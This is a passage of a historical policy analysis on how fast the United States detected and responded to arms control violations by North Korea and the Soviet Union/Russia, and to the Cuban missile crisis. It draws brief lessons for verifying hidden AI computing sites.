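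The unloading also created a new deadline. Albright estimated that the fuel now in the pond contained about 25 kilograms of plutonium, enough for four or five bombs, while American defence officials said five or six. Ashton Carter, then an assistant secretary of defense, said in Frontline's *Ashton Carter* that North Korea was a few months away from reprocessing the fuel.

Albright reported in 1994 that the inspectors stayed to watch the spent fuel. With them at the pond, Washington could expect to learn quickly if North Korea moved the rods. Perry and former President Jimmy Carter later recalled that North Korea had expelled the inspectors by June 1994. The two men may have been thinking of North Korea's withdrawal from the IAEA in mid-June, which did not end inspections.

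### The threat to Seoul

William Perry, the US secretary of defense, had ordered a plan to destroy Yongbyon with conventional air strikes. According to a Pentagon planner's account in Harvard Magazine's *The Korean Nuclear Crisis* (2003), the planners were confident that a strike would collapse the reactor and bury the plutonium. But by about 10 June, nearly all the fuel was in the pond, so burying the reactor would no longer have been enough.

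Perry said in Frontline's *William Perry* that he set the plan aside without rejecting it. He was sure the strike would work, but thought North Korea would quite likely respond with military action, possibly an invasion of the South. Seoul lies within artillery range of the border. Ashton Carter recalled thousands of guns trained on the city, but thought the danger of a nuclear North Korea justified the risk. The previous administration had also debated force, but National Security Archive (2017) documents show that even Dick Cheney, then defense secretary and later the advocate of bombing Syria's reactor, rejected it.

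The most precise casualty figure is a Pentagon estimate that 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean troops would be killed or wounded in the first three months of war. *US foresaw a costly victory in war with NKorea in 1994* (Pennington, 2017) reported the estimate alongside newly declassified documents but took it from *The Two Koreas*, a history by the journalist Don Oberdorfer. The declassified record Pennington quotes is of a 1998 conversation in which Perry said the allies would "undoubtedly win" but that war would involve many casualties.

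The Los Angeles Times' review of Oberdorfer's *The Two Koreas* gives a larger estimate of 1 million deaths, including more than 100,000 American soldiers. The Daily Beast gives 1 million as the minimum number of casualties, a term that normally includes the wounded. Jimmy Carter (2002) wrote that the American commander in South Korea expected more casualties than in the Korean War. Ashton Carter recalled that "many, many tens of thousands of deaths" were expected.

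All of these figures are for a full-scale war. The expected harm from a strike also depended on how likely North Korea was to respond by starting one, and Perry and Ashton Carter offered only impressions of that likelihood. South Korea would have suffered most. Its defence minister, Rhee Byong Tae, told Perry in April 1994 that another war would leave the country "totally wiped out", according to a cable published by the National Security Archive (2014).

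North Korea's chief negotiator warned Gallucci that UN sanctions would violate the Korean War armistice and amount to an act of war, because the United Nations had been a belligerent in that war. The United States broke off talks on 3 June to seek sanctions. A week later, facing Chinese and Japanese opposition, it fell back on a plan to impose them in stages, and a vote was still several weeks away. Perry also wanted to reinforce American troops in South Korea before any sanctions began, because a better-prepared force would suffer fewer casualties.

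North Korea's ability to retaliate therefore slowed even the milder response, economic sanctions. Washington had to prepare for war before it could safely impose them, and its allies in the region had reason to hesitate. North Korea could discourage a reaction, as Iklé had feared a violator might, with conventional weapons alone. The fear of retaliation is even greater between nuclear-armed powers.

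### Eight years of frozen plutonium

In mid-June, Perry was presenting President Bill Clinton with three options for reinforcement when Jimmy Carter telephoned from Pyongyang. Carter had gone there with Clinton's approval, though not as his envoy. North Korea's leader, Kim Il Sung, had offered him a freeze. The administration added a condition that North Korea not restart the reactor. Clinton announced the agreement on 22 June, 41 days after North Korea disclosed the unloading and almost 15 months after the Board's finding.

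The two governments signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October. North Korea would keep its reactor and separation plant shut under inspection and stop building two larger reactors. In return, an American-led consortium would supply fuel oil and build, by a target date of 2003, two light-water reactors, which are less suited to making bomb material. North Korea would dismantle its old plants when the new ones were complete. Inspectors would not see the suspected waste sites until much of the project had been built, which Fischer says meant a wait of at least five to seven years.

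The officials who made the agreement judge it by the weapons North Korea did not build. In 2003 Gallucci said that without it North Korea would have had more than 100 nuclear weapons, while Ashton Carter said several tens. The Nautilus Institute's *Clinton and North Korea* estimated that, with the two larger reactors, the stockpile might have been growing by 10 to 12 weapons a year by the end of the century. Carter's figure is easier to defend, because even if production had started at that rate in 1994, North Korea would have needed about nine years to reach 100 weapons, and the first of the larger reactors was not due until 1995.

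Critics in Congress called the agreement blackmail and appeasement. Senator John McCain told Gallucci that he would have preferred force, if necessary, to such a deal. Gallucci concedes that North Korea cheated by starting a secret programme to enrich uranium. It also kept the unloaded fuel, so for eight years it remained a few months away from extracting several bombs' worth of plutonium.

What produced the freeze is also disputed. Roberts notes that Gallucci credited sanctions with helping to move North Korea's leaders. Sigal, in *The North Korean Nuclear Crisis*, argues that coercion failed and cooperation worked. The timing does not settle the matter, because North Korea accepted the freeze when sanctions and reinforcements were pending and when it might also get something in return.

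The freeze was a postponement, but it was valuable because North Korea never completed the two larger reactors and inspectors could watch the fuel. The enforcers then wasted some of the time they had gained. Ashton Carter admitted that the United States "had fallen asleep on the North Korea issue" until North Korea fired a missile over Japan in 1998.

### The breakdown of 2002

According to Gallucci, by the summer of 2002 the George W. Bush administration had seen a sharp rise in the amount of material North Korea was seeking for enrichment. In October an American envoy, James Kelly, confronted officials in Pyongyang. The Americans said the North Koreans had admitted to the programme, which North Korea later denied. Ashton Carter judged that enrichment would not produce bombs for "many, many months". The plutonium in the stored fuel was a much more immediate danger.

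In mid-November the consortium decided to stop fuel oil deliveries from December. North Korea then announced it would restart the reactor, broke the IAEA's seals and expelled the inspectors at the end of the year. On 10 January 2003 it announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next day, claiming it had served all but one day of its notice in 1993. Pollack, in *The United States, North Korea, and the End of the Agreed Framework*, describes the two governments dismantling almost a decade of diplomacy "with stunning rapidity" while American policy makers were preoccupied with Iraq.

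The decision to stop fuel oil deliveries came about six weeks after the confrontation in Pyongyang, but it made the situation worse. Perry thought that, until the deliveries stopped, both sides could still have continued with the Agreed Framework. The United States had penalized North Korea for pursuing a slow route to the bomb and lost the inspections that held back a faster one. Bush's supporters objected to paying a state that had cheated. Richard Perle, a Pentagon adviser, said in Frontline's *Kim's Nuclear Gamble* that North Korea was blackmailing the United States and should not be paid to negotiate.

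North Korea was now acting openly, so almost no detection delay remained. Perry warned in the same programme that there were "months, not years" before a point of no return. In March 2003 Ashton Carter said that North Korea had moved the fuel rods and might create a fait accompli while the United States was busy elsewhere. Bush said he was seeking a diplomatic solution but kept force as an option, and his administration wanted South Korea, Japan and China to join any talks. Ashton Carter thought force unrealistic until diplomacy had been tried, because South Korea would suffer most from any retaliation.

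Talks among six countries did not open until August 2003. By then, North Korea had, by its own account, finished reprocessing the fuel. It declared in February 2005 that it had nuclear weapons and tested one on 9 October 2006. The Security Council imposed broad sanctions five days later, more than 45 months after the inspectors left.

| | Plutonium separated before 1992 | Fuel unloaded in 1994 | The same fuel after 2002 |
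|---|---|---|---|
| First signal | July 1992, from the samples | April 1994, when North Korea announced the refuelling | December 2002, when it broke the seals |
| Confirmation | 1 April 1993, by the IAEA Board | May 1994 | End of December 2002, when it expelled the inspectors |
| Decision | October 1994, to postpone the question | June 1994, to accept a freeze | 2003, to seek talks among several countries |
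| Action | None | 22 June 1994, the freeze | August 2003, talks; October 2006, broad sanctions |
| Out of reach | By 1991, before inspections began | A few months after unloading | During 2003 |

An earlier attack, in 2003, would have carried the same risk of North Korean guns firing on Seoul, and allied support was weaker. The Nautilus Institute's *DPRK Briefing Book* points out that the problem had been easier to handle when South Korea's government took a harder line than Washington, and that the two governments now disagreed.

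An earlier bargain had better prospects. In 1994 an offer had brought a freeze within weeks, and in early 2003 North Korea still needed some months to finish reprocessing. But Gallucci acknowledged that North Korea might by then have been "unalterably committed" to nuclear weapons. It might also have separated enough plutonium for a test before 1992, so a new freeze could have limited the arsenal without preventing the 2006 explosion. The most promising alternative was to negotiate over enrichment while continuing the oil shipments, which might have kept the inspectors at the spent-fuel pond. That would have delayed the penalty for the violation discovered in 2002.

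## Soviet and Russian treaty violations: years of protest before action

The United States could hardly use force against Moscow, as it had considered doing against North Korea in 1994, because each side could destroy the other with nuclear weapons. Washington could respond to a violation by protesting, withholding other agreements, building matching weapons or leaving the treaty, all of which were slow. In 1983, the United States found a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk that violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, but the Soviet Union did not begin dismantling it until 1990. According to the United States, Russia began testing the 9M729 in 2008, a cruise missile that violated the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. Russia kept the missile, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

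### A radar in the wrong place

The ABM Treaty strictly limited defences against long-range missiles so that each country stayed vulnerable to the other's missiles. Large radars posed a problem because they can either warn of an attack or guide interceptors towards incoming warheads. Michael Krepon, a co-founder of the Stimson Center, explains in Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019) that confining warning radars to the edge of the country helped to distinguish them from radars that guide interceptors.

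The CIA's press clipping *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation* reports that experts thought the Krasnoyarsk radar, which faced north-east across Siberia, could help direct interceptors against warheads aimed at Soviet missile fields. *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (2000) notes that earlier disputes had mostly concerned grey areas of the treaty, and that the two governments had settled them by agreeing on definitions. The radar's position left less room for argument, and by January 1984 the Reagan administration was calling it "almost certainly" a violation.

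The Soviet government claimed that the radar was for tracking objects in space. Prominent American supporters of arms control, including Robert McNamara and George Kennan, publicly rejected this claim, and at least one Soviet official, Vitaly Katayev, privately agreed with them. He conceded in an internal note of 24 December 1986, published by George Washington University, that the radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty because its antenna faced inland. The Soviet government did not admit this publicly for almost three more years, so better American evidence would probably not have brought an earlier admission.

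The defence minister and the General Staff seem to have chosen the illegal inland site largely because it was cheaper. Krepon draws on a book by two former Soviet arms control experts, Aleksandr Savel'yev and Nikolay Detinov, who recall that a legal site in the far north, such as Norilsk, had a brutal climate and nothing to support construction.

### The price of a settlement

The United States could have matched the violation by building its own inland radar, but it had no obvious need for one, and Iklé thought this kind of restorative measure was a weak deterrent. Withdrawing from the treaty would have freed the Soviet Union to build more such radars. A strike could have destroyed the unfinished radar, but it risked nuclear war. Waiting was also fairly safe. Krepon points out that either side could quickly destroy such large installations in wartime, so the United States could still destroy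 the radar if the Soviets finished it.

American officials therefore protested at one compliance meeting after another. The Soviet Union suspended construction of the radar in 1987, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. The United States signed the INF Treaty that December, even though the radar was still standing. It took a harder line in August 1988, when talks to review the ABM Treaty broke up. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says* reported that Washington considered new nuclear arms agreements "impossible" until the radar was gone. Washington was also thinking of declaring a "material breach", which would have given it legal grounds to abandon the ABM Treaty.

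The Soviets had already tried to get something in return for the radar. One internal paper, also published by George Washington University, proposed halting work on it if the United States halted work on its radars in Britain. As a last resort, the paper suggested dismantling the radar if both countries agreed not to leave the ABM Treaty for ten years. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility* reported that Moscow publicly made a similar offer in July 1988. Accepting it would have restricted the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan for a missile defence.

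The U.S. State Department's *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*, a memo to Secretary of State George Shultz, suggested a compromise in which the Soviets would dismantle the radar and reuse some of the equipment, and the two governments would issue a joint statement on the treaty. The Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, proposed turning the site into an international space centre, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. But the United States insisted on complete destruction. An ambassador complained in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post* that the dispute had become a matter of "face".

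In September 1989, fourteen months after the public offer, Gorbachev promised to dismantle the radar without conditions. Shevardnadze presented the public admission that followed in October as proof that Soviet policy was to acknowledge and correct mistakes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. He also said that dismantling the radar gave Moscow the right to demand a clear answer about American radars in Greenland and England, which he accused the United States of modernizing in violation of the same treaty (Los Angeles Times, 1989). The Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990) reported that demolition began in May 1990.

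The United States avoided a ten-year commitment to the ABM Treaty by holding out for those fourteen months. It could hold out because construction had already stopped. If a response takes effect when the violator stops gaining from the violation, this one took effect in 1987 rather than 1990.

### A missile with an innocent explanation

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whether they carried nuclear or conventional warheads. It did not ban similar missiles launched from ships or aircraft. A state could test those on land, but only from a fixed launcher built solely for testing.

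In November 2018, Daniel Coats, then the US director of national intelligence, told reporters how Russia had exploited this exception (*Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, Office of the Director of National Intelligence). Russia first tested the 9M729 from a fixed launcher, flying it well over 500 kilometres, which would have been legal for a naval missile. It then tested the same missile from a mobile launcher, flying it less than 500 kilometres, which would have been legal for a short-range missile. To prove a violation, American analysts had to show that both kinds of test used the same missile.

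The range was also hard to measure. The treaty defined it as the distance a cruise missile could fly before running out of fuel, but a missile can turn in flight or stop short of its limit. Regular inspections had ended in May 2001, as the treaty provided, and The Foreign Service Journal (2020) argues that this left the treaty vulnerable to violation. However, inspectors could visit only designated sites, so they might have missed a secret programme anyway.

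### Where the eleven years went

The reasons for the delay overlapped, so the periods below can't simply be added together.

The United States took at least three years to establish that Russia had breached the treaty. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American talks with Russia, told Congress that the United States knew of Russia's missile tests in 2008 but learned only later in the series that the missile was ground-launched. The administration told Congress of its concerns in late 2011. It raised them with Russia in May 2013, told NATO in January 2014 and publicly accused Russia that July.

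A treaty's own rules can also delay action. In a 1983 article, Senator Malcolm Wallop complained that under SALT II, an agreement on long-range weapons, differences that made a missile a banned new type could not count as a violation until its twelfth test. He also thought leaders were slow to declare violations because they would then have to propose a new policy. Reagan's national security adviser recommended the article to the president, and it is now in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Soviet Arms Control Compliance and US Policy* (1983).

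Some members of Congress suspected that the Obama administration had kept quiet about the missile to protect New START, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons. The timing fits that suspicion, since the treaty entered into force in February 2011, months before Congress heard about the tests. But Congressional Research Service analysts think it likely that American agencies needed data from more launches. A shortage of evidence less convincingly explains why the United States took another year and a half to confront Russia.

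Protecting intelligence sources slowed the public case, because any detail that helped prove it might also help Russia hide its next project. The United States did not publish the missile's Russian name until November 2017, 40 months after accusing Russia. In private it had given Russian officials more, including the coordinates of the tests and the names of the companies involved. According to Coats, Russia kept asking for details to learn how the Americans had detected the missile.

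In the meantime, outside experts guessed at the wrong missiles, and Russia denied that the 9M729 existed. It acknowledged the missile only after the name became public, and then insisted that its range was legal. Even after Coats's statement, a Russian military journalist, Alexander Golz, could say only that Russia had tried to conceal an illegal test "if Coats' account is accurate", according to DW's *Russia's controversial 9M729 missile system*. The Krasnoyarsk violation had been easier to prove because the radar's location and direction were sufficient evidence.

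NATO took almost five years from its first briefing to accept the finding. In October 2018 its secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, still called a violation only "the most plausible assessment". The allies endorsed the American conclusion on 4 December. Their distrust of American evidence went back to at least the 1980s. Roberts recalls that the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its proxies in that decade of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, and failed to persuade many allies. But NATO's doubts don't explain why the United States stayed in the treaty so long, since President Trump announced the withdrawal six weeks before the allies agreed.

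The wish to save the INF Treaty explains more of the delay after 2014. The Obama administration wanted Russia to return to compliance, as did the Trump administration until October 2018. Some analysts proposed suspending New START as a penalty, but others warned that Russia might then stop the inspections Washington used to monitor Russian long-range forces.

### Russia's counter-accusations

Russia said the 9M729 was an improved version of a permitted missile and had flown less than 480 kilometres at its maximum range, in a test in September 2017. Coats complained that it refused to answer questions about the earlier, longer flights. It also accused the United States of breaking the treaty in three ways:

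- Target missiles: American tests of missile defences used targets that flew to banned ranges. The United States replied that these targets had never carried weapons and that the treaty allowed such research.
- Armed drones: Russia argued that they met the definition of a cruise missile, since they were unmanned and flew with wings. The United States replied that drones return to base and that the treaty did not restrict reusable aircraft.
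- Launchers in Romania: The United States had installed missile interceptors there in a land-based version of the Mk-41, a naval launcher that can also fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. American officials said the land version lacked the software and equipment to do so.

Russia's complaint about the launchers had the most substance. Congressional Research Service analysts concluded that the launcher did not meet the treaty's definition of a banned launcher, but thought it would be hard to convince Russia that it differed from the naval version. They suggested that the United States might take extra steps to reassure Russia.

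In January 2019, Russia offered to exhibit the 9M729 if the United States demonstrated that its launchers could not fire cruise missiles. A commentary in The Moscow Times (2018) had suggested a similar exhibition, at which experts could estimate the missile's range from the size of its fuel tank. The Americans rejected the offer, arguing that an inspection could not confirm how far the missile flew, and demanded that Russia destroy it. An exhibition might have narrowed the dispute, but it could not have explained the flights from the fixed launcher. Russia then put the missile's canister on public display, but NATO governments did not attend.

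### Matching and withdrawal

The INF Treaty resulted from an earlier decision to match Soviet missiles. In 1979 NATO agreed to deploy 572 American missiles in Europe while offering to negotiate. The first arrived in late 1983, and the Soviet Union agreed to a ban in 1987, so the strategy worked but took eight years.

Repeating it after 2014 would have been harder. The United States had no such missile ready, and although members of Congress proposed developing one in July 2014, the Pentagon's research became official policy only in December 2017. The Pentagon later planned to test a cruise missile in August 2019 and thought it might deploy the missile 18 months later, about four years after Russia had deployed its own. The treaty permitted research and design work, so the United States could have started earlier without breaking it. It would still have needed countries willing to host the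 missiles, and in June 2019 NATO said it had no intention of deploying new land-based nuclear missiles in Europe.

Withdrawal was quicker. Trump announced it on 20 October 2018, citing Russia's violation and the growing missile forces of China, which had never joined the treaty. In December his administration gave Russia 60 days to comply, as Shephard Media's *US gives Russia 60 days to comply with nuclear treaty* reported. The administration gave formal notice of withdrawal in February 2019, and the treaty ended on 2 August.

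Withdrawal left the United States free to build the same kind of missile, but it removed no Russian ones. Stephen Rademaker, a former American official, had told Congress that Russia might welcome withdrawal and that the American response to the violation should not look like a reward. In 2007, a Russian defence minister had told his American counterpart that Russia wanted to leave the treaty. Supporters of withdrawal answered that it made little sense for the United States to obey a treaty that Russia was violating.

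| | Krasnoyarsk radar | 9M729 missile |
|---|---|---|
| First signal | 1983 | 2008, when tests began |
| Confirmation | January 1984, by the United States | Between late 2011 and July 2014, by the United States; December 2018, by NATO |
| Decision | Protest from 1984; August 1988, to refuse new arms agreements | October 2018, to withdraw |
| Action | Construction stopped in 1987; demolition from May 1990 | August 2019, withdrawal took effect |
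| Out of reach | Never | Russia finished testing by 2015, but the United States could still match the missile |

### Militarily significant violations

The United States could tolerate these delays partly because many officials did not think the violations were changing the military balance much. Since the 1970s, American officials had judged verification by whether it could detect "militarily significant" violations in time to respond. In *Presidential Report to the Congress*, the physicist David Hafemeister quotes Paul Nitze's version of this standard, which required the response to deny the violator the benefit of the violation. He also quotes Secretary of State James Baker, who added in 1992 that verification should reveal patterns of marginal violations that posed no immediate risk.

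By Nitze's test, a radar that will become useful in ten years is a minor threat to a country that can counter it in five years but a serious threat to one that needs fifteen.

Hafemeister, who had examined arms control treaties for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, considered the Krasnoyarsk radar a clear violation but not militarily significant, because it could not help shoot down American missiles. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* argued that Soviet violations had often been militarily significant, and gave missile-tracking radars as an example. The Krasnoyarsk radar would have mattered most as part of a nationwide missile defence, and the Soviets would have needed years to build the rest of one.

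Opinions also differed over the 9M729. In early 2017 the US defence secretary, James Mattis, said it would not give Russia a "significant military advantage". American officials had acknowledged during the Senate's 1988 debate on the treaty that the Soviets could aim their long-range missiles at Europe instead. But Coats thought the new missiles gave Russia a cheap way to threaten Europe without using up those forces. By October 2018 Mattis was calling the situation "untenable".

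### If the balance could change in months

Russia deployed the 9M729 eight years after first testing it. But if a hidden computing site could give a state a decisive lead in AI within twelve months, three years would be far too long to work out what the other side was doing, as would 40 months of protecting sources or five years of persuading allies. Even the months between the discovery of the Krasnoyarsk radar and the first formal accusation would use up much of the available time.

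Acting faster would also mean acting on weaker evidence. In 1987 American agencies were evenly divided over whether Soviet nuclear tests had exceeded an agreed limit on their size. Reagan broke the tie by accusing the Soviets of a "likely" violation. Hafemeister, who worked on the question at the State Department, recounts that the Americans had misjudged how the geology of the Soviet test site affected their seismic estimates. The United States dropped the charge in 1990, after measurements at the site. If it had retaliated within months, it would have punished the Soviets over a charge it later withdrew.

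Krasnoyarsk shows that patient pressure can work. Koch and colleagues attribute the outcome to American resolve outlasting Soviet resolve, though they add that Moscow might have held out if Gorbachev had not come to power. Gorbachev wanted a treaty reducing long-range weapons, and the United States could withhold it. The United States had far less to bargain with over the 9M729 missile, because Russia already wanted out of the INF Treaty. The Krasnoyarsk violation was also easier to undo, since demolishing the radar removed its whole benefit. Destroying the 9M729s would have left Russia with what it had learned from testing them. Similarly, closing a hidden data centre might leave the violator with copies of the AI systems it had trained there.

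The United States could also wait because the Soviets stopped building in 1987, two years before they admitted the violation. A similar halt at a suspected AI site would give governments time to argue about the evidence, but only if the halt came early and the other side could verify it.

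## Cuba, 1962: a response within eight days of the photographs

The United States responded to the Soviet Union much faster in 1962 than it later did over the Krasnoyarsk radar or the 9M729 missile. On 14 October an American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in western Cuba. Eight days later President John F. Kennedy announced a naval "quarantine" to keep out more weapons, and six days after that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles. But the Soviets had been delivering missiles for a month before the flight, and the United States had not photographed that part of the island since August.

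No treaty banned the missiles, but the Soviet Union had given assurances that it would not send them. In September its news agency, TASS, said Soviet military equipment in Cuba was only for defence. In a press clipping released by the CIA, Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, said the Soviet ambassador had also told him that Cuba would receive no ground-to-ground missiles.

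### From the photographs to the settlement

- 14 October: The U-2 took 928 photographs of western Cuba in six minutes.
- 15 October: Analysts identified medium-range ballistic missiles.
- 16 October: McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, told Kennedy at 8:45 a.m. Kennedy met his main advisers before noon.
- 20 October: After four days of secret meetings, Kennedy chose a quarantine over an air strike.
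- 22 October: He announced the discovery and the quarantine on television.
- 23 October: The Organization of American States endorsed the quarantine, according to Dickinson College's timeline.
- 24 October: The quarantine took effect.
- 27 October: Soviet forces shot down a U-2 over Cuba. Robert Kennedy met the Soviet ambassador to discuss American Jupiter missiles in Turkey.
- 28 October: Khrushchev announced that he would withdraw the missiles.

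The quarantine could block further weapons shipments but not remove the weapons already in Cuba. By 27 October Soviet ships had turned back, but work at the missile sites was continuing "on a crash basis", as The Saturday Evening Post (1962) reported that December. The settlement was partly a trade. According to Holland's *The “Photo Gap” that Delayed Discovery of Missiles* (2005), Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to dismantle the Jupiter sites in 1963. He also had forces ready to attack, so it is hard to separate the effect of the bargain from that of the threat.

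### Forty-five days without photographs

In the spring of 1962 the CIA flew U-2s over the length of Cuba twice a month. The flight of 29 August revealed eight anti-aircraft missile sites in the western half of the island. John McCone, the head of the CIA, suspected that the Soviets wanted to blind American reconnaissance before bringing in nuclear missiles. Most officials disagreed, because Moscow had supplied the same anti-aircraft missile to other friendly states. McCone had by then left Washington to get married and spent most of September on his honeymoon in France.

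The anti-aircraft missiles also made flights over Cuba riskier, since one of the same type had brought down a U-2 over the Soviet Union in 1960. The worry grew after a U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace on 30 August and Taiwan lost one over China about ten days later. On 10 September the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, argued that losing one over Cuba would cause an uproar at home and abroad.

The CIA had proposed one long flight for the rest of September. Rusk and Bundy had it replaced with four shorter flights, two of them entirely outside Cuban airspace. The other two were to cover the Isle of Pines, off the south coast, and part of eastern Cuba. None would pass over San Cristóbal, about 60 miles west of Havana, where recognizable missile equipment arrived on 17 or 18 September.

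Holland attributes the decision partly to distrust. Rusk and Bundy believed that the CIA and the Pentagon had trapped Kennedy into the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, and Bundy asked the committee that planned the flights whether anyone involved might want to provoke an incident. Congressional elections were also due in November, and Kennedy saw the Soviet build-up mainly as a domestic political problem.

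The CIA blamed the weather for the delay. The agency launched a U-2 only if it expected less than 25% cloud over most of the important targets. A paper that McCone (1963) circulated in *Memorandum from McCone, February 27* attributes the delay "solely" to the forecasts, and says that the only flight between 5 and 26 September produced no usable photographs. Bad weather explains why the four flights took until 7 October. None of them covered San Cristóbal because nobody had approved a flight there, though the weather might have delayed that flight too.

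In September, reports from a Cuban agent and several refugees pointed to missiles near San Cristóbal. Senator Kenneth Keating also publicly claimed that there were missile bases in Cuba, but officials dismissed this as partisan, according to War on the Rocks' *Discovering Soviet Missiles in Cuba*. On 4 October McCone complained to the committee overseeing Cuba policy that nobody had photographed western Cuba for more than a month. The committee asked for a study of the alternatives and, five days later, approved a single flight. Bad weather and training an air force pilot to replace the CIA's delayed the flight another five days.

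### How much of the time detection used

On 16 October Marshall Carter, McCone's deputy, told Kennedy that the sites could be fully operational within two weeks, and that one missile might be ready much sooner. By 20 October the CIA thought the most advanced site, at San Cristóbal, could already be fully operational. If work there began on 17 September, the site took 33 days to become ready, and Kennedy learned about it on day 29. Detection therefore took almost nine-tenths of the time before the site was ready, about the same share as in Syria. With Carter's two-week estimate for all the sites, the share is about two-thirds.

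| | Date | What is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| First signal | September 1962, from agents and refugees | McCone suspected missiles in August, without direct evidence |
| Confirmation | 16 October | Nothing important |
| Decision | 20 October | Kennedy reviewed the air strike again on the 21st |
| Action | 24 October, the quarantine; 28 October, the Soviet agreement to withdraw | How much the quarantine contributed to the agreement |
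| Out of reach | From about 20 October for an air strike | The missiles were still open to a negotiated withdrawal |

The last date for acting depended on the response chosen. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, insisted on 16 October that any air strike must come before the missiles were operational, because the Soviets might otherwise launch some first. By his rule, the time for a strike was running out two days before Kennedy's speech. According to Naftali and Zelikow in *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, favoured an attack whether or not the missiles were ready. They thought the missiles substantially changed the strategic balance, while McNamara thought they did not change it at all.

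Historians disagree about how much the reconnaissance gap mattered. Holland quotes Raymond Garthoff, a leading scholar of the crisis, who thought finding the missiles a week or two earlier in October would not have changed Kennedy's situation. Holland replies that finding them a week to ten days later could have changed it greatly, because some missiles would already have been ready to fire and the elections would have been nearer.

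Both may be right, since Kennedy had just enough time to deliberate. But discovery in late September might have helped more than Garthoff's comparison suggests, because a quarantine could then have stopped some of the weapons at sea.

### What made a fast response possible

Analysts identified the missiles within hours of receiving the photographs, whereas the United States needed at least three years to establish what the 9M729 was. The missiles matched Soviet weapons that American intelligence already knew about. McNamara told Kennedy that he had tried and failed to prove they were something else. Heitchue (2022) notes that the Soviets also made the analysts' work easier by not hiding the sites from aerial photography.

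Kennedy consulted only about 15 people directly and chose a response without first asking allies to agree. He followed his public schedule to keep the discovery secret, and on 18 October he met the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, without revealing what he knew (Robert Kennedy, *Thirteen Days*, 1969). McNamara guessed that the secret would reach Congress within about a week, so Kennedy could not have deliberated in private for much longer.

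American forces were close by. According to the transcript in the JFK Library's *Off the Record Meeting on Cuba* (1996), McNamara said on the first evening that the air force could attack the missiles on 24 hours' notice and fly more than 700 sorties a day. Kennedy could therefore threaten military action while he considered milder measures.

Kennedy had also warned publicly in September that the United States would not tolerate such missiles. The warning came too late to deter the Soviets, who had probably decided to send them in early summer, but it largely committed him to responding. He told his advisers that perhaps he should have said the United States did not care, but that doing nothing after such a warning would increase the danger.

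The quarantine gave Kennedy an option between protest and attack. McNamara proposed a version of it that same evening, combining a blockade on offensive weapons with open surveillance of Cuba and a threat to attack the Soviet Union if Cuba attacked the United States. He thought diplomacy alone would probably fail, and would give the Soviets time to finish the missiles, which would rule out a later strike. McNamara recalled in Time that the administration said "quarantine" because a blockade is an act of war.

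In the American Presidency Project's *Television and Radio Interview* (1962), recorded that December, Kennedy said the quarantine's advantage was that it let him go further if it failed. He also thought it had proved stronger than expected, because the Soviets did not want Americans to stop ships carrying secret equipment.

### How a week of deliberation changed the response

Kennedy was at first inclined to bomb the missile sites. "We're certainly going to do number one," he said on the morning of 16 October, referring to that air strike, according to the JFK Library (1996) transcript. The open question was whether to attack Cuba's airfields and anti-aircraft sites as well.

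Opinion moved unevenly towards restraint. On 17 October McCone proposed a 24-hour ultimatum followed by a massive strike. The next morning, after analysts found two sites for longer-range missiles, even McNamara wanted "more prompt and decisive action", according to State Department records. But *Handwritten notes of meeting made by McCone, October 19* records that the president had tentatively decided on a limited blockade.

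The JFK Library's *Minutes of the 505th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1962) records that on 20 October Kennedy noted that more missiles would become operational during a blockade. General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, wanted to strike the missiles before the Soviets could hide them. After the meeting, he told his colleagues that it had not been "one of our better days", according to the State Department's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 20*.

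The air strike looked worse the more closely Kennedy's advisers examined it. The Joint Chiefs thought that hitting only the missiles would leave Cuba's aircraft free to retaliate, so they expanded their rough plan to 700–1,000 sorties a day for five days. McNamara expected an attack on the missiles and airfields to kill or injure perhaps two or three thousand Cubans.

The State Department's *Memorandum of conversation among the President, Attorney General, Secretary of Defense* records "complete agreement" by 21 October that military action must include an invasion and occupation. McNamara and Taylor told Kennedy that bombing was not certain to destroy every missile. In the department's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 21*, the air force chief put the chance of hitting the known targets at 90%.

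Teaching American History's *Notes on Meeting with President Kennedy During the Cuban Missile Crisis* record that American officials assumed there were about 48 missiles in Cuba but had located only about 30. If so, a strike that destroyed every known missile would have left about 18.

### Whether a faster response would have been safer

On 16 October the CIA had no evidence that nuclear warheads were stored near the launchers, and McNamara thought it possible that none had reached Cuba, but warheads were already there. Kennedy repeatedly asked where they were, but the CIA never gave him a definite answer, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Photographs That Prevented World War III*. In the second week analysts wrongly settled on a guarded site near the port of Mariel. The Americans also didn't know that Soviet troops had short-range nuclear missiles that could have destroyed an invading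 force.

If Kennedy had acted within a day or two, he would probably have ordered an air strike, and an invasion might have followed. An invasion could have led to nuclear war, although nobody knows whether Soviet officers would have used their short-range nuclear weapons. Kennedy thought a decision in the first 24 hours would probably have been less prudent. He was defending a policy that had succeeded, but the recordings from 16 October support his view.

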